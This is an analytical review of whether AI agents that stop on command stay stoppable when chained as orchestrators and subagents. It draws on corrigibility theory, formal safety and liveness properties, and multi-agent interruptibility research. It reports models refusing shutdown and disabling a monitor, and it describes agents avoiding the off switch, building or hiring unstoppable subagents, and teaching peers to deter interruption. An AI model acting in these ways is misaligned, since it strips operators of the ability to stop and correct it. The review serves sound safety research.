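# Whether shutdownability survives when AI agents are chained together

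## What it means for one agent, and for a chain of agents, to be shutdownable

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running code, sending e-mail or paying a bill. An agent is *shutdownable* if it halts when it receives a valid stop signal (an order to halt from an authorised party) and does not act to prevent that signal. Developers can build this into a single agent and test for it. But many agents now work in groups, in which some start, instruct or wait for others. Such a group is an *agent chain*, even if it branches or loops. The agent that delegates work is an *orchestrator*, and the agents that receive it are *subagents*. A chain does not necessarily stop when told to, even if every agent in it does.

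OpenAI offers software developers a ready-made chain of this kind. A root agent can create subagents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them, and the subagents can create subagents of their own. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents a run creates. An interrupt ends one agent's current turn but keeps its context, so a follow-up task can restart it. Cancellation is similarly local in A2A, a protocol through which separately built agents exchange work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) points out that cancellation in A2A applies to individual tasks.

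Lawmakers mostly think of shutdown as a single switch. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that this vocabulary makes stopping look like one decisive mechanical act. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that such a switch for AI is still more an aspiration than a reality.

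### Disposition, mechanism and outcome

"Shutdownable" is hard to define partly because people use it for a disposition, a mechanism and an outcome, and an agent can have any of these without the others.

A shutdownable agent is disposed neither to refuse an order to stop nor to work around it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tests for this by cutting off a recording of an agent at work, inserting a shutdown request and logging the next response. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, 0.8% of responses did not comply on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

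When Biyani and colleagues ran the command-line tasks without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a non-compliance rate of 23%, compared with 0% with the check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files and query results. An agent that halts for anybody is easy to sabotage, which is why the definition includes the word "valid". These tests also covered one agent at a time, and on the two benchmarks the researchers measured only replies and ran none of the commands that the models proposed.

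An agent's shutdown mechanism works if its process halts on the signal. A model asked to send an e-mail only emits a request, as Perez observes, and a separate program holds the account and sends the message. That program is ordinary software, so an operator can stop it by, for example, revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model would prefer. The mechanism may therefore work even if the agent argues against being shut down. If the agent agrees to stop, the program around it may still carry on with the next scheduled job.

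Even in a single program, the shutdown mechanism has several parts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out conditions for the software around a model. The central condition for stopping is that no new tool call or model request begins after the stop. Joshi's own software passed the test for that condition but failed the broader checklist item on stopping, because an item fails if any tested part of it fails.

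The outcome the operator presumably wants is that no effect follows the stop. An *effect* is a change outside the agent system that the agent cannot undo alone. To determine whether an effect came before or after the stop, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An e-mail reaches that point when it is handed over for delivery, and a payment when the request that captures the money is made. Computation before the commit point does not count as an effect. Khan requires that no further effect of the run occur once the caller has observed a cancellation or a timeout. Agent software can break this rule even with a single agent. If a tool runs in a separate thread, the caller may see the run as cancelled while the thread goes on to complete the action.

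### What the theorists require of one agent

Most theoretical work on the subject concerns the disposition, and it starts from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. In their model an agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score for how things turn out. They set five requirements:

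1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the pressing about.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

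An agent that scores a fixed amount for shutting down after the button is pressed can have a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. If the amount is too low, the agent gains overall by giving up some of its score to keep the button unpressed, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it is too high, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues prove both results and knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. They grant that simple agents are easy to stop. The problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building new agents that have no button.

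Philosophers have since narrowed the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) starts from a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any shutdown request and requires the agent to comply only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since it may be acceptable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. In the specified circumstances, the resulting agent shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request, and it otherwise does its job well.

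Narrowing the problem this way is reasonable for one agent. But both narrower versions omit the rule on what an agent may create, the only one of the five requirements that concerned a second agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) calls this rule "corrigible progeny".

### An orchestrator, a researcher and a payment worker

Suppose a company has an orchestrator, O, that handles its invoices. O starts a researcher, R, which works out what the company owes, and a payment worker, W. R sends its findings directly to W, and for each finding W places a payment order in a queue. The queue is a separate service that pays the orders in turn and keeps running after W stops.

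The company tests each agent alone by sending it a stop signal in the middle of a task. O halts without starting another agent or making another call. R halts just as promptly. W also halts and places no further orders in the queue. None of them objects or stalls, so all three pass on both disposition and mechanism.

Then comes a real run:

1. R sends W a finding about a first invoice, and W places the first order in the queue.
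2. R sends W a finding about a second invoice.
3. The operator sends O the stop signal, and O halts.
4. The queue pays the first order.
5. W, still running, reads the second finding and places a second order.
6. The queue pays the second order.

Two payments go out after the stop. The first would have gone out even if W had halted at the same instant as O, because W had already sent the order. The second goes out because nobody sent W the stop signal, which W would have obeyed. Perez describes both patterns in general terms, noting that a halted system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and that a halt at one site may leave the activity running at another.

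A stricter test than the company's would have watched the bank account as well as W's process, and it would have caught an order that was still in the queue when W stopped. That is a good reason to test outcomes. But even that test would not have caught the second payment, because any stop test of W begins by sending W a signal. In the real run no signal was sent, so how W responds to one had no bearing on what happened.

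### The question in formal terms

Computer scientists have a standard way to put the matter. They treat a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a *property* as a set of such sequences. A program satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set. The *parallel composition* of several programs, written A₁ ∥ A₂ ∥ … ∥ Aₙ, is the system they form when they run at the same time and exchange messages. The question is then:

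If each agent Aᵢ satisfies a stop property Pᵢ, does A₁ ∥ A₂ ∥ … ∥ Aₙ satisfy the system's stop property P?

If the answer is yes whenever every part has its property, the property *composes*.

For the invoice system, let P be "after O receives the stop signal, no payment goes out", and let each Pᵢ be "after this agent receives a stop signal, it takes no further action except to halt". In the shortest run that violates P, W places an order, O receives the signal and halts, and the queue then sends the payment. O satisfies its property because it only halts after the signal. W satisfies its property trivially because it never receives a stop signal, and R does nothing, so it satisfies its property too. The system therefore violates P even though every agent satisfies its own property.

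The queue is not an agent, but perhaps the premise should cover it too. We could then give it its own property, "no payments after the queue receives a stop signal". The result is the same, because the queue receives no stop signal in this run either.

For stop properties this weak, four events are enough to show that a chain of shutdownable agents need not be shutdownable. A stronger choice of Pᵢ, or a restriction on how the agents pass messages, authority and work to one another, might guarantee that the chain is shutdownable, but this is harder to settle. Whether real agents could meet either condition is a separate question.

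### Safety and liveness

It also matters whether P is a safety property or a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that the field still uses. A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. Formally, every infinite run that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into compliance. A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. (A run that terminates counts as infinite by repeating its last state forever.) The practical difference is whether watching a run for a finite time can show the property to be false. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) treats this as the defining difference.

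"No effect after the stop" is a safety property. If a payment goes out after the stop signal, the execution up to that point is enough to prove a violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

"After the stop, every agent eventually halts" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider count termination among their examples of liveness, along with any claim that one kind of event always eventually leads to another. However long W has kept running after the signal, it may still halt later, so no tester can ever catch an agent violating such a claim, which makes it a poor contract term.

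Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property again. "Every agent halts within *d* seconds of the stop" is violated as soon as W is still running after *d* seconds. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) attributes this change to the assumption that time keeps advancing. Without that assumption, a mathematical model can fit infinitely many steps before the deadline, so that W never halts but no finite part of the run reaches *d* seconds. Such runs have to be ruled out, and a real clock does this.

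Even if each agent has a deadline of *d* seconds, the whole chain may take longer to shut down. Suppose every agent passes the signal to its subagents only at the end of its *d* seconds. O then has *d* seconds, R and W have until 2*d*, and agents at the *k*-th level have until *kd*, even if messages arrive instantly. In a tree whose depth has no fixed limit, such as the one OpenAI provides, there is no fixed bound on the time the whole chain takes to shut down.

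A system can halt and still have effects afterwards, or stop having effects without halting. If O, R and W all halt immediately and the queue then makes the payment, the system meets every deadline but violates "no effect after the stop". If the bank closes the account while W loops forever, there are no effects, but W never halts. Khan deliberately uses only safety clauses, so a system that never does anything again would satisfy them. An operator usually wants both a halt and no later effects. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split in this way, into a safety property and a liveness property.

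A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. One example is that once the stop is in force, the queue accepts and pays nothing. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. The number of agents still running is the natural choice, but it works only if running agents cannot keep creating new ones.

Researchers and engineers have given four main answers to whether shutdownability survives when agents are chained together. The most optimistic is that a chain is shutdownable if its members are, provided that each agent creates only shutdownable agents. Others hold that interaction destroys shutdownability, because agents that stop reliably alone can learn from one another's interruptions or interfere with one another's halting. A third group holds that it survives if agents exchange messages, authority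 and work under stated conditions, whatever their internal design. A fourth group would not rely on the agents, and would add an external check that blocks every effect issued under authority that has been stopped.

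## The view that shutdownability is inherited: agents that create only shutdownable agents

The optimistic answer grows out of the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, the rule about what an agent may create. If agents follow it reliably, a proof by induction carries the property down a chain of any length. It has two premises:

1. The first agent is shutdownable.
2. Every shutdownable agent creates only agents that are shutdownable and that follow this same rule.

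It follows that every descendant of the first agent is shutdownable. Applying the rule once covers its subagents, applying it twice covers their subagents, and applying it *k* times covers the agents at the *k*-th level, so the argument holds even if the tree has no depth limit. Each agent must inherit the rule itself. If W stopped on command but could create agents of any kind, the argument would not cover the agents W created.

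This is an attractive way to get a guarantee because nobody has to know in advance which agents a run will create, and developers need to check only one agent and one rule. An orchestrator also often creates a subagent by giving a new prompt to the same model it runs on, so it's plausible that the subagent will behave like its parent. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise.

### Why an agent might build something without a stop

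Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through small games in which the second premise fails. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is, and learns about it from the human's behaviour. Such an agent should accept shutdown, because an order to stop is evidence that it was about to do something the human dislikes.

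Carey adds a programming error that gives the agent's reward formula the wrong sign in 10% of games. Independently, the human's preferences take one of two forms with equal probability, and under one of them the faulty agent causes a loss of 50. That happens in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The best possible outcome is worth only 2, so the human loses on average, whatever orders they give.

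Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown order raises the game's value to the human to 0.9. But the agent can receive the order only in certain states, and the faulty agent avoids those states if it can. Carey then tries *utility indifference*, which gives the agent as much utility for shutting down as it would have got by carrying on. This works if avoiding those states slightly lowers the agent's utility. If avoiding them slightly raises it, perhaps because the agent can reuse the shutdown button's hardware, the agent avoids the button again.

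The detour can also represent an agent removing its own shutdown mechanism. On that reading, an agent that doesn't mind being shut down may still turn itself into, or build, an agent that can't be shut down, even for a trivial gain. Carey would prefer that shutdown depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the agent have a slight incentive to keep it.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) directly examines the choice between subagents, using a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. It can also build a second petrol line run by a subagent, and the price is the same whether or not the subagent has a stop function.

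Holtman's first corrigible agent is indifferent between the two. A correction to its reward removes any reason to hasten or delay the button press, but as a side effect the agent invests roughly as if nobody would ever press the button. So he adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent working under the post-button rewards could not reach a minimum score. With that penalty, the agent builds only the line that can stop. Even then, the stop signal takes one time step to reach the second line, which makes ten more petrol cars after the press.

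The penalty works because the reward function counts petrol cars. Holtman points out that if the subagent made only petrol *engines*, an unstoppable subagent would not lower the score, and none of his simulated agents would have a reason to give it a stop function. For such cases he relies on what he calls an emergent incentive. An agent that is unsure which subgoals it will pursue later does better with subagents it can stop and redirect, so it will probably build them that way even if that takes some extra resources. Holtman assumes that this incentive is enough to satisfy the fourth requirement, though he would welcome further safeguards.

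This seems reasonable as a prediction about competent agents, but it only gives the parent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable *by the parent*. That isn't enough for an operator who wants to stop a subagent after the parent has halted or against the parent's wishes.

### Five ranked utilities and a rule for creating agents

Nayebi offers the most complete formal version of the inheritance view. In his basic game, an assistant can act, propose an action and wait for a human to approve it, or switch itself off. It has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

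1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty for side effects, measured as changes in a set of other quantities compared with doing nothing.
5. *Task reward*: the assistant's ordinary usefulness, which never exceeds a size *B*.

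The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Each weight is larger than the next, with gaps wide enough that no amount of task reward can pay for a lie or an unapproved act. The proof works by substitution. Take any policy that sometimes acts without approval, and replace each such act with a request for approval. The policy then gains at least

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

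each time, which the gaps make positive, so the original policy was not optimal. Replacing a lie with a true statement gains at least Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅. Removing an avoidable side effect gains at least Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅, where *c* is the smallest penalty above zero that the caution utility can give, and is at most 1.

Subagents enter when the game has many rounds. One of the available actions is now *spawn*, which starts a new process from some source code, model weights or a prompt, and the state of the game includes a list of all active subagents. An assistant counts as corrigible if it meets four conditions:

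- **C1.** If the human or the assistant chooses "off", the game enters a permanent shutdown state.
- **C2.** The assistant does not interfere with the switch or increase the expected loss of human control.
- **C3.** Every subagent it spawns meets C1 to C3 in all later rounds.
- **C4.** Otherwise, it pursues its task.

C3 is the second premise of the induction. Nayebi's main theorem on many rounds, Theorem 3, assumes C3 by defining the spawn action so that each new agent gets its parent's five utilities. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an assistant free to write any prompt or program would choose to create a corrigible agent.

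The assumption could hold, because whoever writes the software that starts subagents could make it copy the values every time. Nayebi suggests hard-wiring them this way. But then the guarantee comes partly from that software and only partly from the parent's disposition.

The model also greatly simplifies stopping. "Off" sends the entire game to the shutdown state, so the theorem doesn't address how a stop would pass from a parent to its subagents. The optimal assistant also waits for approval before every action, so fifty faithful copies of it would all wait for the human.

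### How much the failure bound guarantees

Real agents learn their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Theorem 3 allows for both. For a run of *T* rounds, it bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the assistant gives to a reward one round later. *C* is small when the three margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are large. The last factor grows with *T* because late rounds count for little in a discounted total, so an assistant can make a serious mistake in round ten and still have an almost perfect overall score.

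The bound on this probability covers only the parent's own conduct, and it does not count creating a bad subagent as a failure. Each descendant would need its own bound.

The margins raise a further problem. Changing one action can affect every later round, and Nayebi bounds the resulting loss by

ε₀ = 2Bₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ), where Bₘₐₓ = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

The theorem requires all three margins to exceed ε₀. This is a severe demand on γ:

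- Δ₃ is less than α₄, because *c* is at most 1.
- Bₘₐₓ is more than 4α₄, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄.
- So ε₀ is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ).
- Δ₃ can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ < 1/9.

The first margin lowers the limit further, to γ < 1/11. For Δ₁ to exceed ε₀, α₁ must be larger than α₃ + α₄/2 + ε₀/2, which raises Bₘₐₓ.

Nayebi argues in his appendix that the limit on the discount factor γ is 1/3 in the most favourable case, because a designer can increase α₄ until Δ₃ is large enough. But α₁, α₂ and α₃ must stay above α₄, so they must increase too, which raises ε₀. For higher discount factors, he suggests clipping the rewards. If the same cap *M* applies in every round, however, a substitution can gain at most 2*M* in its own round, while the later loss can be 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), so the argument still fails once γ reaches 1/2. Nayebi's February 2026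 version keeps the same definitions of Δ₃, Bₘₐₓ and ε₀, so the problem remains.

An assistant with γ below 1/11 gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the current one, whereas Holtman's simulations use a γ of 0.9. Each extra round adds a term to the bound that is more than eleven times the previous one. Over ten rounds the last factor is at least 2.6 billion, so ε · C would have to be less than about four trillionths to guarantee a failure probability below 1%.

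As it stands, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about an imperfect agent that plans ahead, but that doesn't show that assistants with these five utilities would misbehave at ordinary discount factors. A tighter estimate of the later losses might give a useful bound, and if there are no errors, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

### Checking an agent that is not a copy

A subagent's values might not be a copy of its parent's, perhaps because an attacker has changed them. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can check, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent is still corrigible. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing while it runs the program and then misbehaves if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such agents will misbehave could also predict whether any program will finish, which is the halting problem,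 and no algorithm can solve that.

This is a limited problem for inheritance, because a parent doesn't have to judge every possible agent. It can refuse to create any that it can't verify, and exact copies are the simplest class to accept.

Nayebi also describes an exception for short runs. He claims that a checker can simulate a fixed number of steps repeatedly to decide, in a reasonable time, whether an agent will misbehave within them. The test in his proof is weaker than this claim, because an agent counts as safe only if it has zero probability of misbehaving within the limit, but the test passes any agent whose estimated rate is below one in four. An agent that ignored a stop in a tenth of runs would usually pass. More runs and a stricter threshold would catch that agent, but no amount of sampling can distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one.

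### Paying agents to accept a stop

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to give the agent a reason to follow the rule. The method turns almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, and Hudson counts shutdown as a kind of update.

First, the agent gets the option to refuse any update at no cost. Each action then comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. The new reward for either version is

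Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

Q is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose that going straight to the task is worth 10 under the original goal, that disabling the stop channel first would waste effort and reduce this to 9, and that δ is 0.5. The new rewards are:

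| Action | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the task | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disable the stop channel first | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent's best choice is to go straight to the task and accept a stop if one comes. It gains nothing by disabling the channel, because Q already assumes that it can refuse without losing anything. It also gains nothing by provoking a stop, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update.

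Some evidence suggests that this works for one agent. In a simple grid world where the shutdown signal fired 90% of the time, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one setting and 92% in another. Agents trained in other ways did so in fewer than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could, but only 1% of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. None of these tests involved subagents.

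For subagents there is a recursive version. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Hudson makes two changes:

- The agent can refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants as well as itself. Otherwise a stoppable subagent would look like a poor investment, since someone might stop it halfway through its work. Q now assumes that this won't happen.
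- Any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal incurs a penalty larger than the difference between the best and worst possible values of Q. However useful such a subagent would be, creating it can then never be the best choice.

Hudson's Theorem 3.6 shows that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and performs as well as the *penalised* goal until an update request arrives. If the most useful subagent is unstoppable, an agent with the penalised goal already forgoes it, so that loss doesn't appear in the theorem's comparison.

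This goes further than Nayebi's theorem in one respect, because the agent now has an incentive to make the right choice. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create bad agents, and producing that list is much of the original problem. Nayebi's undecidability result implies that no algorithm can produce it for agents in general. Hudson leaves a full definition for later and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would miss most of what today's orchestrators do, because O creates W by writing a prompt for a model that someone else has already trained.

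### One failure among fifty agents

The induction also treats its premises as certain. Suppose instead that each agent has a 1% chance of failing to stop, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* agents fails is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 agents and 39.5% for 50. To reduce the probability for 50 agents to 1%, each agent's chance of failing would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

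A rate of 1% falls between the average rates that Biyani and colleagues measured on their programming and command-line tasks. At those averages, the chance that at least one of 50 independent agents fails to comply would be 33% for the programming tasks and 84% for the command-line tasks.

Agents that share model weights probably don't fail independently, because whatever confuses one is likely to confuse the rest. In the extreme case, all 50 fail together or none does, and the probability of any failure is back to 1%. A milder case is perhaps more realistic. Suppose 2% of situations confuse the model, and each agent has a 50% chance of failing in those situations. Each agent still fails 1% of the time overall. At least one of the 50 fails in only about 2% of runs, but in those runs about 25 fail at once.

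On average, half an agent fails per run in every case. Sharing weights means that fewer runs have failures, but more agents fail at once when they do. A company that can deal with one stray payment worker but not with 25 might be better off without shared weights, even with a 39.5% chance of failure.

If an agent creates the wrong kind of subagent, the guarantee is lost for that subagent and all its descendants. Suppose every agent starts three subagents, down to the fourth level, making 120 agents below the root. If one of the root's three subagents is not bound by the rule, the induction no longer covers that subagent or its 39 descendants. The same failure at the fourth level affects only one agent.

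### Agents that nobody in the chain created

Even if every premise held with certainty, the induction would cover only descendants. In the invoice system, O started R and W, so the rule covers them. The rule implies that W would stop if it received a signal, but not that a signal would ever reach W. The rule doesn't cover the queue, because the queue existed before O started.

The same is true of any tool or outside agent that the chain uses. If O sends part of its work to a supplier's agent, O has created nothing, so Hudson's penalty for bad creations does not apply. A penalty on creation alone could make matters worse, because an agent that wants an unstoppable helper but would be heavily penalized for building one still has reason to hire one that already exists. R and W are also peers, since neither created the other. The induction doesn't cover how they affect each other, including what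 each might learn from the other's interruptions.

A broader duty might cover some of these cases. Thorstad notes that the original account of corrigibility also included a duty to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons. An orchestrator with this duty might at least notice that its queue has no stop mechanism. Thorstad sets this duty aside because it goes beyond the shutdown problem.

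It is also unclear how far a stop *should* reach. Holtman imagines that the car factory's agent has founded and subsidised a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. When someone presses the button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it may also disband the club, and whether it would have to stop the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests property rights as a starting point, so that a stop would apply only to what the agent owns. Under that rule, O's stop would leave the supplier's agent running.

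## The view that interaction destroys it: agents that learn from each other's interruptions

The inheritance argument does not cover agents that affect one another as peers, and their interaction can undo guarantees that hold for each agent alone. The clearest proof comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Even if two agents both use a learning method that provably disregards their own interruptions, one can still learn to prevent the other from being interrupted.

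### One learner that disregards its interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers value the outdoor work more.

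Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world that the agent should learn about. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- The *initiation function* I determines whether to interrupt the agent now, for instance because someone has pressed a button.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent gives way when I calls for an interruption.
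- The *interruption policy* is what the agent does when it gives way, such as stopping all motion.

θ must stay below 1 early in training, because an agent that always obeys interruptions may never learn what some actions lead to, but θ must approach 1 in the long run. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any initiation function and interruption policy, some such θ lets it learn the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

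Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this because of a single term. Both keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q-value available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next)

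Here *r* is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. If an interruption forces the next action, Sarsa's target includes the forced action and Q-learning's does not.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a world with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. There *a* gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 2 and always choosing *b* in the first state is worth 1.8. If interruptions make the agent take *b* in the second state at least half the time, trying to always choose *a* is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values always choosing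 *a* at 2 and keeps choosing it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in general, given enough exploration, and that standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put two such learners on the same road. Adam's self-driving car is in front, and Bob's is behind and can't pass. Both cars earn reward for travelling fast and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. The trouble develops in stages:

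1. Adam often takes control of his car and brakes. Bob never interrupts his.
2. Adam's braking slows both cars, so both earn less.
3. When Bob's car is very close behind, Adam doesn't brake, because he is afraid of a collision.
4. Bob's car learns that following closely earns more overall, despite the small penalty.
5. Snow falls and Adam needs to brake, but Bob's car is too close.

Even occasional braking by Adam can make tailgating the better choice for Bob's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's car earns a reward of 10 a minute at full speed and 4 when Adam is braking, and that tailgating reduces that reward by 1. If Adam brakes 30% of the time when he has room, keeping a safe distance earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average, and tailgating earns 10 − 1 = 9. If Adam never braked, keeping a safe distance would earn 10.

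Adam's car still obeys him perfectly and would pass any test in which someone pressed the brake, but Adam has become afraid to press it. This differs from the invoice system, where the second payment went out because nobody passed the stop signal on to W.

Using Q-learning in both cars doesn't help, because it only keeps a car from learning from its own interruptions, and Bob's car is never interrupted. Bob's car encounters Adam's braking as slow traffic, which it is supposed to learn about. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could exploit this by braking in a pattern that teaches Bob's car something dangerous.

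### A definition that works for groups

Orseau and Armstrong's definition depends on the agent learning the best policy. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and the agents may never settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions leave the learning process itself unchanged. A group has *dynamic safe interruptibility* if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

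1. **Infinite exploration.** For some θ that rises to 1, the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. **Independence from interruptions.** Once the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action are fixed, the probabilities of each agent's next Q-values do not depend on θ.

In symbols, with Qₜ standing for the tables of all the agents at step *t*, the second condition is

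Pr(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = Pr(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a).

Interruptions therefore can't create a new resting point for the learning process. But they can make some states more common than others, and if the group could settle at more than one resting point, this may tip it towards one of them.

The first condition limits how fast θ can rise, and the schedule θ = 1 − c/log *t*, with *c* between 0 and 1, meets it. El Mhamdi and colleagues also give a schedule based on *n*, the number of visits to a state, but it looks too fast. The chance that every agent explores without interruption then falls as 1/n², and the sum of those chances is finite, so some combinations may occur only finitely often. Taking the 2*m*-th root of *n* instead of the *m*-th root, where *m* is the number of agents, would fix this. The theorems still hold because they need only one working schedule.

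For the second condition, El Mhamdi and colleagues define a *neutral* learning rule as one whose update formula doesn't use θ and whose data don't depend on θ once the state, the Q-values and all agents' actions are fixed. Q-learning is neutral, but standard Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next action, which an interruption may have determined.

### Agents that see what everyone did

Whether a neutral rule is enough depends on what the agents can observe. *Joint action learners* see every agent's action after each step and keep a separate Q-value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a group of these learners has dynamic safe interruptibility if its rule is neutral and it explores enough. An interruption can change which combination occurs, but the reward and the next state depend only on the combination, so what an agent learns about each one stays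 the same. A single agent with the same rule also has the property, so in this setting it carries over from single agents to the group.

This may not protect Adam. Bob's car would now assign keeping its distance a value of 10 when Adam drives on and 4 when he brakes, and neither value would change with how often he brakes. But the car chooses only its own action. If it predicts Adam's from experience, it will expect him to brake whenever he has room, and it will tailgate again. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that anticipating other agents brings the dependence back and suggest extending the second condition to every quantity that influences an agent's choice.

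Joint tables also become enormous. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations in every state. For this reason, and because agents often can't see one another's actions, many systems use *independent learners*, which keep values only for their own actions.

### The matching game

Independent learners can fail even in a game with one state and two actions each. El Mhamdi and colleagues adapt their example from the penalty game, a coordination problem introduced by the computer scientists Claus and Boutilier. Agents *a* and *b* both receive the payoff shown:

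| | b₀ | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 1 | 0 |
| **a₁** | 0 | 1 |

Both agents use Q-learning, with γ set to 0 so that a Q-value is an average payoff. At every step an operator tries to interrupt both agents, and each interruption succeeds with probability θ, independently of the other. When interrupted, *a* plays a₀ and *b* plays b₁. An agent that isn't interrupted chooses at random with probability ε, and otherwise plays the action with the highest Q-value.

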